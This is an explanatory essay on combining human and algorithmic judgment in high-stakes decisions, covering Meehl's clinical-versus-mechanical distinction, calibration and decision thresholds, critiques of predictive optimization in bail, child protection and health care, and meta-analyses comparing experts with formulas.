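# Combining human and algorithmic judgment in high-stakes decisions

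## What human judgment and algorithmic judgment are

Many decisions with serious consequences depend on a prediction about one person. An emergency doctor has to predict whether a patient's chest pain will turn into a heart attack, and a judge setting bail has to predict whether the defendant will come back for trial. Professionals have mostly made such predictions by weighing the facts in their heads. For about a century, researchers have also built formulas to weigh the facts, and psychologists, doctors, economists and computer scientists have studied whether professionals or formulas predict better and how an institution might use both. In this field, an algorithm is any procedure run by formula or computer that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation, including both a points table on a laminated card and a language model.

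In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that has since eased. The doctor talks to him, examines him, looks at the heart tracing and blood test, and concludes that he can go home. The hospital also calculates a risk score from his age, medical history, heart tracing and blood result, which gives him a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next month. Hospital policy is to keep anyone above 10%, so under the policy he would stay, despite the doctor's conclusion.

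The doctor and the algorithm could disagree for different reasons. The doctor may have contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the algorithm lacks. Perhaps the man has kidney disease, and his blood marker has run high for years. Or the doctor may have the same facts as the algorithm but weigh them differently. Or the doctor may accept the 12% and still think that a night on the ward is the worse option for this man. The first disagreement requires checking what goes into the score, the second requires evidence about which weighting is more accurate, and the third is not about prediction.

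### Collecting facts and combining them

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, drew the field's central distinction between collecting information about a person and combining it into a prediction. Collecting information includes interviewing, examining and testing the person and searching old records, while combining it means drawing one conclusion from all those facts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, similarly described the clinician's main task as collecting, evaluating and assimilating information, such as laboratory results, test scores and visible symptoms.

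The field's two main terms describe only how the facts of a case are combined. Clinical judgment means combining them in one's head, in any profession, so the term covers parole boards as well as physicians. Mechanical prediction, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, means combining them by a fixed rule, so that the same inputs always give the same output. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count regression equations, simple unweighted sums, actuarial tables and computer programs as mechanical prediction, provided that anyone who repeats the procedure gets precisely the same answer. The rule need not be a good one, so even a more or less arbitrary cut-off on a single test counts.

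The inputs to a mechanical method don't have to be objective either. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored 30 variables from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some, like the duration of the psychosis, were close to plain fact. Others were heavily interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman also set the weights by judgment, based on how often earlier studies had mentioned each factor and how much importance they had given it. The scale was still mechanical, because adding up the ratings required no discretion. Conversely, clinical judgment often relies on facts that a machine collected, as when a doctor reads a laboratory analyser's printout and thinks it over. "Human versus machine" is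 therefore a loose description of what Meehl was comparing.

Clinicians often reply that they use both methods, so there is nothing to argue about. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where ideas come from both experience with patients and statistics, but not for single cases. In a single case, someone or something has to turn the facts into one prediction, and a patient with chest pain cannot both go home and stay. But the clinicians' reply is stronger than Grove and Meehl allow if someone specifies who or what makes the final decision when the two methods disagree. "Using both" is then a definite procedure that researchers can test like any other.

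### Where the question came from, and why it came back

In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published the earliest empirical comparison of the two ways of forecasting behaviour that Grove and Meehl know of, a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men and their conduct on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the nature of the crime, his age and the number of previous offences, and counted how many of them expert opinion regarded as favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts of success on parole. By 1954 Meehl could find about 20 such comparisons. His review of them caused what he and Grove call "considerable anxiety in the clinical community" and prompted a long series of further studies. A retrospective, *Clinical versus statistical prediction: the contribution of Paul E. Meehl* (2005), credits him with making the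 question central to applied psychology and persuading readers that it was a genuine problem.

For decades, a person usually had to code the facts before a formula could use them. Machine learning, in which a program fits its own rule to a large body of past cases, has reduced that need because such programs can work directly from scans and electronic records. The textbook page *Predictions Based on the Actuarial Method* treats this as continuous with Meehl's work, since extracting correlations from large bodies of data is now called data mining. Language models can also read free-text notes, ask a patient questions and answer in sentences, so they can do some of the collecting of information as well as the combining.

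Language models also don't fit neatly into the old definitions. Operators commonly run them with some randomness in word choice, so the same notes can produce different advice from one run to the next. Such a system is an algorithm, but it is mechanical prediction only if its operators set it up so that identical input gives identical output. Even then, a trivial rewording of the notes may change the answer, a problem that a points table doesn't have.

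### What makes a prediction good

The simplest measure of predictions is accuracy, the share that are correct. Errors come in two kinds. A false positive, or false alarm, is a prediction of an outcome that does not happen, as when a hospital keeps a patient who was not going to have a heart attack. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to predict an outcome that does happen.

Accuracy alone can mislead when the outcome is rare. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a hypothetical study of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the men without one. Among 1,000 such men, the test finds 40 of the 100 cancers, misses 60, and raises 90 false alarms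 among the other 900 men. It is right about 850 men, or 85%. Never doing a biopsy would miss every cancer but be right about 900 men, or 90%.

Unlike this test, which gives a yes or no, many algorithms give a probability, which can be good or bad in two separate respects. Discrimination, the statistical term for ranking, is whether people who go on to have the outcome tend to get higher numbers than people who do not. Calibration is how well the numbers match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 patients given a 12% risk of a heart attack will have one. To show how much discrimination and calibration can differ, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking would stay the same, and so would any statistic that measures only ranking, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would reasonably decline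 the biopsy.

Calibration is as good a test of people as of algorithms. If someone writes down a doctor's estimates, such as "one in twenty," the hospital can check them against its records.

Meehl defended applying group frequencies to individuals, and according to the 2005 retrospective, nobody has significantly improved on his analysis since. The long-standing objection is that we can learn nothing from a group frequency about this particular man, who will either have a heart attack or not. If that objection worked, it would also rule out judgment from experience, because a doctor who sends the man home based on experience is also relying on earlier patients, without having counted them.

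### From a probability to a decision

A risk of 12% does not settle whether the man should stay. Vickers and colleagues describe a model that puts a patient's risk at 40% in a clinic where nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. The clinic can't use the model to make decisions because it has no decision threshold, the probability above which one acts. The relative harm of the two kinds of error determines that threshold.

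The derivation is short. Let *p* be the probability of the outcome. Keeping the man in is a mistake if no heart attack was coming, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Sending him home is a mistake if a heart attack was coming, so the expected cost of not acting is *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

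If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), so one should act when the probability is above 10%. The policy in the invented case uses this threshold. Whoever wrote it in effect considered sending home one man who then has a heart attack as bad as keeping nine men in unnecessarily.

The same formula shows the relative weight a person places on the two errors, based on the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below it. This means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A program that answers "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, which is usually implausible in medicine.

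Weighting the errors also changes which policy is best for the 1,000 men with raised PSA. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the test's 60 misses and 90 false alarms add up to 630 units of harm. Never doing a biopsy leads to 900 units, and so does doing a biopsy on everyone. The test is clearly the better policy, even though it is less accurate than never doing a biopsy.

Few people can readily state a cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting with a 1% risk, at which nobody would do a biopsy, and a 99% risk, at which everybody would, then moving the two figures closer together until the doctor is unsure. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The threshold can legitimately vary between patients. Someone with school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early and so have a low threshold, while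 an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may have a higher one. For this biopsy, Vickers and colleagues would consider a threshold above 20% unreasonable.

The "cost of a miss" is the harm that acting would have averted, which can be much less than the whole harm of the outcome. Vickers and colleagues imagine a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient at 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A severe outcome therefore doesn't justify a low threshold if nobody can prevent it, and the hospital in the invented case ought to ask how much a night on the ward helps a man who is about to have a heart attack.

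Real choices often have more than two options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering another test and derives two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating immediately. The same general principle applies in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan has the user assign a cost to each combination of prediction and actual outcome, then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses the threshold approach to evaluate programs that screen for opioid misuse, comparing each program with treating everyone and treating no one at thresholds from 5% to 50%.

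An institution can thus let an algorithm estimate the probability and set the threshold itself. It can check the 12% estimate against past cases, but those cases can't determine how many needless nights in hospital are worth one averted heart attack. If the man with chest pain looks after a wife with dementia, his doctor might set the threshold at 20% and discharge him without disputing the score. Setting a threshold is easier in medicine because the same patient mostly bears both kinds of error. In a bail decision, the defendant is harmed by a false alarm but somebody else may be harmed by a miss, so no single person's preferences could determine how to weigh the two errors.

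### The basic arrangements

For the chest-pain decision, a hospital could choose among five basic arrangements:

- The doctor decides alone, with no score in view.
- The algorithm decides alone, so that everyone above 10% stays and nobody reviews the result.
- The doctor sees the score as advice and then decides, with the power to override it, that is, to depart from what it recommends.
- The doctor rates what only an examiner can observe, such as how typical the pain is of a heart attack, and a formula combines those ratings with the other facts.
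- A rule set in advance sends each case either to the algorithm or to a doctor, an arrangement that researchers call deferral.

Under Meehl's definitions, a doctor who sees a formula's score and then decides is still exercising clinical judgment, because the doctor makes the final combination of the score with the other facts in the file. The doctor can catch a broken-leg case, one with a rare and decisive fact that the formula ignores. But the doctor is also open to automation bias, which is following an automated recommendation without adequate checking, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A formula that uses the doctor's ratings as inputs is mechanical prediction, even if every number in it came from a person.

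Dividing cases between a model and an expert requires a threshold, which determines how many cases the expert sees. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers a model that estimates the probability of cancer from measurements of breast-cell samples. If the probability is high enough, the sample is referred for expert review or a confirmatory biopsy. The study examines thresholds between 5% and 30%. Choosing 5% implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while choosing 30% implies that it is a little over twice as bad.

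## Deciding whether an algorithm should be used at all

Four of the five arrangements for the man with chest pain involve a score. Before choosing among them, the hospital has to decide whether to use a score at all. It can't decide this on accuracy alone, because even a formula that predicts better than all of its doctors may be predicting the wrong outcome.

Meehl's claim for formulas applied only under four conditions, which Recht (2025) sets out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*: the question has a short list of possible answers (as in "Will this man have a heart attack within a month?"), the facts are in a form that a machine can read, the formula and the clinician work from the same facts, and everyone judges the predictions by their average success. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as "What is wrong with this man?"

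### Whether a prediction would settle the matter

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't change the weather. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call such choices "prediction policy problems" and argue that they are common. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined dozens of real systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* and found no such case. Usually the action changes the outcome, so the decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option.

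A student may have a high predicted risk of dropping out because he is failing or because he plans to move to another city, and tutoring would help only if he is failing. Similarly, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, built to help a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, can give a family a high score because of abuse or because of poverty. Material help would relieve the poverty, but the score doesn't show which problem the family has.

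Wang and colleagues also describe a hospital algorithm that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. The asthma patients had done better because staff were more likely to put them in intensive care. The rating was an accurate forecast under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would withdraw the treatment that had made the risk low. Sonja Starr makes the same causal point in her 2014 critique of risk scores in sentencing, which is discussed in the online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). The scores estimate the chance that someone reoffends under current conditions, not how a longer sentence would change that chance.

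Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians who say they want to change behaviour rather than predict it are still making predictions, because they choose a treatment expecting it to make a good outcome more likely. This is true, but the prediction is about how a patient's outcome would differ with and without the treatment. Records of past patients normally show only one of these outcomes for each patient, so estimating the difference takes an experiment or strong assumptions.

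Kleinberg's group use hip and knee replacement as their main example. They trained a model on Medicare records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues count those postponements as wrong decisions. That count is one-sided because it leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. Wang and colleagues also object that the model predicts death, not benefit, and that patients differ in how much they want the surgery and how much risk they will accept. This objection is sound, because patients can reasonably differ on these things, just as two men can choose different thresholds for a biopsy.

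Some decisions depend only partly on a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that judges also weigh deterrence and retribution. A defendant's risk of rearrest has no bearing on how much punishment a burglary deserves. Treating a problem as one of prediction can also lead people to overlook a better remedy. Courts use risk scores to decide which defendants to detain because they might miss their hearing, but Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of the date reduced missed appearances.

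### Whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters

An algorithm can learn only from outcomes that somebody wrote down. Wang and colleagues compare what several widely used systems are meant to predict with what they actually predict:

| System | What the institution cares about | What the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail) | Risk posed by a released defendant | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date |
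| Allegheny tool (child protection) | Maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years |
| Optum ImpactPro (health care) | Medical need | Cost of care |

Cost is a poor measure of illness when some people have less access to care. If two patients are equally sick, the one who rarely gets to see a doctor will cost less and so appear healthier. Similarly, arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In the United States, heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes rearrest a biased measure of reoffending, and there is no direct record of reoffending that could be used to correct it.

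Accuracy figures don't reveal this problem, because developers calculate them against the recorded outcome. The Allegheny tool's creators reported in 2017 that it was 77% accurate at predicting foster placement within two years of an investigation, and compared this to the accuracy of a mammogram. They later found that the original estimates were too high, because the training data included information the model should not have had. Even a correct figure would have measured only how well the tool predicted placement. A high score also brings a family more scrutiny, which makes placement more likely, so the score can help produce the outcome that counts as a correct prediction.

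Errors in a proxy weaken a score if they are more or less random, but if they differ by group, the institution will help or punish the wrong people, and a larger dataset won't fix this. An institution can check for the problem by asking which people would be recorded as having the outcome when they didn't. Missed court dates are a fairly good proxy by this test because the court observes them directly, although the record may not distinguish a defendant who fled from one who couldn't get time off work.

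### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict children's life outcomes. They used data from a study that had followed thousands of families with children born around 2000 in large American cities. From information covering birth to age nine, the teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and layoffs. The organisers kept some families' outcomes secret and scored every team on those.

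To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 variables on 2,121 children to learn from. The score was a version of R², where zero means no better than guessing the average for everyone and one means perfect prediction. The best model for grades scored 0.19. Across all six outcomes, Salganik and colleagues found that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that R² values are hard to compare between outcomes, partly because some outcomes were rarer than others. In the training data, 6% of families had an eviction and 21% had a layoff. But this problem with the measure doesn't easily explain why scores were low for every outcome.

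To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = variation among people who look identical in the data + average squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people.

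They call the gap "learning error" and the variation "irreducible error," since no method can remove the variation without different data. The interviews showed where the variation came from. One girl's father died after the last measurements, and her mother became depressed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 in the term that counted, when he was attending an online school from the basement and often playing video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Another girl did much better than predicted, perhaps because of people no survey question had covered: relatives and an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning.

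Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so most combinations would have no past case to learn from.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that any of this error should be called irreducible only relative to a stated set of information, because an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of facts may be easy to predict from another. *Large language models predict cognition and education* offers some support for this. Language models working from essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better, though this is evidence from one cohort, whose schooling was unlike today's. Still,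 the Challenge shows what researchers could predict over six years with a very good survey, and it would be a mistake to apply its result to predicting a heart attack within a month.

Poor predictability is a problem for people as well as algorithms, since Lundberg and colleagues' equation applies to a social worker's forecast as much as to a program's. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal-justice expertise, and that a formula using two facts nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. These results give a court little reason to buy the more complicated system or to think that a judge can predict much more accurately.

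A common measure for these tools is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. These tools predict better than chance, but much less accurately than a label like "high risk" suggests.

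### Whether the local cases resemble the ones behind the algorithm

In 2017 Epic, one of the largest health-technology companies in the United States, released a ready-made tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals used the tool over the next five years. In 2021 an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients whose data had not been used to build the model, found an AUC of 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the tool's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had claimed. After this study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version, according to Wang and colleagues. Because the 0.63 applies to that withdrawn version, a hospital choosing a sepsis tool today needs figures for the specific tool it is considering, preferably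 from its own wards.

Training an algorithm on more data doesn't guarantee that it will fit the place where it is used. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that indicated a substantial risk in the original data indicates a much smaller risk in these places, so a court that keeps the original threshold detains too many people.

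Long before either example, Grove and Meehl answered the worry that a formula won't transfer to a new setting. They argued that a formula that beat clinicians by 20% in several studies elsewhere could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead, and that clinicians also trained in other places with other patients. This is a good reply when the formula starts with a large lead and loses little of it, but the sepsis tool shows that a hospital can't assume either. Their more useful suggestion is to have a trainee or clerk record the formula's hits and misses for a few hundred ordinary cases, which a hospital could do without letting the score affect anyone's treatment.

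### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues turn these worries into an argument against a whole class of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future event in a person's life and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A points table that a committee wrote by hand falls outside the definition, and so does a model that imitates past admissions officers. Their argument has five steps:

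1. The public puts up with these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Keeping those promises is therefore a minimum condition of legitimacy.
2. Seven weaknesses undercut the promises. Four are the problems already described. The others are that calibrated scores can't have equal false-positive rates for groups with different underlying rates, that a proper appeals process uses up the savings, and that people change their behaviour to suit the score.
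3. The weaknesses come from steps that every such system goes through, such as choosing an outcome and collecting data, so they should turn up everywhere. From 387 reports, articles and web pages the researchers picked eight important systems, and they found evidence of all seven weaknesses in each one.
4. Technical repairs either fail or give up what made the approach attractive. Measuring the effects of loans by experiment, for instance, means waiting years to see who repays.
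5. The developer or agency should therefore have to justify a system before using it, instead of critics having to prove harm afterwards.

Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the journal version, they write instead that its problems cause it to fail "on its own terms."

The third step is weaker than it looks. The researchers grade the evidence as partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 pairings of a system with a weakness, including all seven for a life-insurance score. They blame company secrecy and a lack of research, and they are probably right. But even strong evidence that a system has a weakness wouldn't show that the weakness is severe enough to make the system worse than what it replaced.

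Human decision-makers would fail many of the same tests. A judge without a risk score also learns about arrests rather than crimes, rarely finds out how detention affected a defendant, and may have gained experience in another county. Grove and Meehl are scathing about professionals who call it unethical to use a formula before validating it locally but keep no record of their own success. Requiring evidence only for the algorithm favors the existing practice by default, however bad it is.

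Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They also propose alternatives other than a professional's intuition. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, for scarce places that nobody can allocate by reliable prediction. Another is a short list of public categories, as in the early American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, which put health workers and older people near the front. People could see roughly when their turn would come and argue about the order. The notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* similarly argues that even a formula that is no fairer or more accurate than judges is more explicit and public, so voters can control it and researchers can improve it. That is true of a points table on a court's website but not of COMPAS, whose model the public cannot inspect.

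Whoever proposes using an algorithm should probably bear the initial burden of proof, provided that a comparison is enough to meet it. They should show that the algorithm does better than both current practice and a simple public rule on the same tests.

### What group statistics can say about one person

Grove and Meehl argue that group frequencies should guide decisions about individuals when we don't know everything that will determine the outcome. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, since someone who knew every cause in his life could tell what he would do. But nobody knows every cause. A patient considering a dangerous operation wants to know how many people die from it, and would not be satisfied if the surgeon answered that each patient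 is unique. Similarly, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once should obviously choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five, even though he will either live or die and there will be no second round.

Recht shows how much follows from agreeing to judge predictions by their average. Take everyone who looks the same in the data, let *q* be the share of them who have the outcome, and give them all the prediction *p*. Their average squared error is

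*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best prediction for each person is then the group's frequency, almost by definition. Recht calls this a "rigged game," and he thinks that a doctor or a judge may properly consider benefits to a person that the average leaves out. That is a reason for discretion over what to do. It doesn't help a clinician who claims to predict better, because he makes predictions about many people and someone can count how often he is right.

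Choosing the group is difficult. Grove and Meehl use Meehl, then 75, as an example. His risk of dying within a year starts at the figure for white men his age, goes up because of a damaged heart valve, and comes down because he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking. Each figure is a correct frequency for some group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with enough people for a stable frequency, but stability is a matter of degree, and ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups. So the 12% for the man with chest pain is the risk among patients who share the few facts the score uses, and kidney disease might put him in a group with a different risk.

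### The claim to a judgment of one's own

A defendant could accept all of this and still say that the court owes him a judgment of his own case, with reasons he can answer. Better predictions don't resolve this objection, because it is about how an institution is allowed to treat him.

Grove and Meehl consider the complaint that using statistics means treating a person like a white rat or a flipped coin. They reply that how a professional reaches a decision is separate from how he treats the person in front of him. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because it did best in studies can still listen and be kind. Their argument works well in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing, but less well for bail, where the defendant never asked for the decision and may lose his freedom for other people's safety.

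Stronger evidence supports the demand for reasons. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to correct it. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. In Allegheny County, a glitch produced wrong risk scores for some families, who could not object because they didn't know about the error.

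To contest a decision, people need to see the data about them, understand how it led to the result, and reach someone with the power to change it. A points table can be easier to contest than a judge's impression, which is hard to disprove. For example, a defendant can show that a clerk counted somebody else's conviction. But a model with 3,305 inputs, like the one for joint replacement, is nearly impossible for a patient to follow. A simpler rule is often almost as accurate. Wang and colleagues report that FICO, the credit-scoring company, kept simpler regression models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better. Hearing appeals still takes staff time, and an institution that can't pay for it shouldn't use the algorithm. Some laws also require human review.

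Explaining a score doesn't answer every objection to it. A defendant might understand how his age raised his score and still think it wrong to jail him because of his age. A judge may also count age without saying so, which is worse in one respect because nobody can object to it. People have the strongest claim to be judged as individuals when a single authority imposes a serious burden on them and they can't go elsewhere. The claim is much weaker when a hospital uses a score to offer extra care.

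### When to refuse, and when refusing is the costly choice

An institution should not use an algorithm when the question is what someone deserves or wants, because a forecast can't answer it. It should also refuse if it needs to know the effect of an action but has only records of what happened under existing practice, or if the recorded outcome differs from the real one in ways that correlate with race or access to care. A score isn't worth using if it barely improves on a simple public rule, if the institution can't test it on its own cases, or if it can't allow people to challenge it. If a cheap measure such as a reminder works for everybody, the institution may not need to predict who needs it.

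Refusing to use an algorithm can harm patients when someone will make the prediction anyway. A hospital that rejects the chest-pain score still has to send some men home, using estimates that perhaps nobody has checked. The refusal harms patients if the outcome is clear, comes soon and matters in itself, and if a local trial shows that the formula makes fewer harmful errors than the staff do. Those patients are unlikely to find out, because a hospital that never calculates the score has no record of the cases in which it would have been right.

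More than 400,000 people in the United States are detained awaiting trial. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges with a machine-learning model for bail decisions could reduce the number of people in pretrial detention by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The estimate has to account for selective labels, since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, and it may well be too high. But even if the true figure were only 10%, a court that refused the algorithm would be jailing one in ten of its detainees with no gain in safety.

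## Comparing experts and formulas on the same cases

A hospital that wants to know whether its chest-pain score predicts better than its doctors could test both on the same patients for a few months. The doctors would write down a probability for each patient before seeing the score, and a month later a clerk would check which patients had had a heart attack. Researchers have made comparisons like this since Burgess's parole study, and formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. But the formulas' advantage depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison, and in one group of medical studies there was hardly any.

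### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing experts with formulas requires both to judge the same people at the same point. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) excluded studies that did not meet this condition. An earlier review of appendicitis had found that statistical tools raised fewer false alarms than doctors. The 2015 review excluded most of the studies behind that finding because the tool and the doctors had assessed different patients or had assessed them at different times.

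Researchers also have to state what each side knows, and two choices are defensible. If the doctor and the formula get the same file, the comparison shows which combines facts better. If the doctor also talks to and examines the patient, as on an ordinary shift, it shows which procedure would serve the hospital better. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues took the first approach in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They never let a formula use a fact that the human judge lacked, with one partial exception, where the formula's result came from one earlier meta-analysis and the judges' result from another, so it isn't clear that the judges had seen the same information.

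A formula should face cases that its builders did not use. Fitting a formula to past cases picks up accidents of the sample along with real patterns, so the formula looks better on those cases than it will on new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer fits a formula with 10 predictors to the records of 60 employees and gets an R² of 0.25. The usual adjustment, for *n* people and *k* predictors, is

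adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1),

which brings 0.25 down to about 0.10. On new applicants the formula would probably do a little worse still. Kuncel and colleagues applied a correction of this kind. They also threw out results from formulas whose authors had chosen the predictors after checking which ones correlated with performance.

A doctor and a formula can agree about every patient's risk and still make different errors if they use different cut-offs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot in the lungs. With a cut-off at 5% risk, the formula misses 5 clots and raises 400 false alarms. The doctor, using a cut-off at 20%, misses 30 and raises 100. A careless researcher could report that the formula was safer or that the doctor was more efficient, even though their risk estimates were identical. If a miss counts as nine false alarms, the doctor's results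 are better (370 units of harm against 445), but if it counts as twenty, the formula's are better (500 against 700). To compare the risk estimates themselves, researchers can set both sides to flag the same number of patients, or ask the doctors for probabilities and compare how well each side ranks patients.

The last requirement is that someone who doesn't know either side's predictions records everyone's outcome. Grove and Meehl suspect that outcome ratings were contaminated in Wittman's electroshock study, which probably inflated the psychiatric staff's success rate, though Wittman's scale still did much better. Sanders and colleagues found related faults in many studies of blood clots. Sometimes the doctor's opinion or the rule's result influenced which confirmatory test a patient got. Sometimes the rule's result helped determine the final diagnosis, so the rule was tested partly against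 itself. They judged 27 of their 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of four areas.

### What the reviews of many studies found

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, while the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage held across different tasks, professions and levels of experience.

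The 10% average describes few of the individual studies. If the ties contributed roughly nothing to it, the formulas' lead in the 63 studies they won must have averaged over 20%. Someone considering a formula for a new setting therefore has roughly equal chances of a large gain and no gain, and a small chance of a loss. When the two methods tie, the less expensive one is the better choice. A clerk can add up a points table in a minute and free a psychologist for other work, but a hospital that would have to buy software and retrain its staff could sensibly keep its current method.

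Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature among the eight exceptions that might identify a field in which clinicians do better, but found none. They attributed these results to chance and to clinicians having had more data than the formula. The second explanation matters more than they allow. If a clinician is more accurate because he knows more, a hospital that can't add that knowledge to its formula would be better off relying on him.

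But extra information doesn't always help. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the available data included a clinical interview. This counts against the common complaint that researchers handicap clinicians by giving them a file and no patient, since an interview is what clinicians say they are missing. The finding doesn't show that meeting people is useless. A psychologist judging a candidate's character and a surgeon discovering a rigid abdomen both rely on meeting the person, but only the surgeon has a physical sign with a well-understood connection to the outcome.

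*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) compared statistical predictions only with those of mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years, each a standardised measure of the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the gain was 13%. If this is a proportional gain, a formula would be right for 68 clients in 100 where a practitioner was right for 60. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the setting where the data were gathered, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

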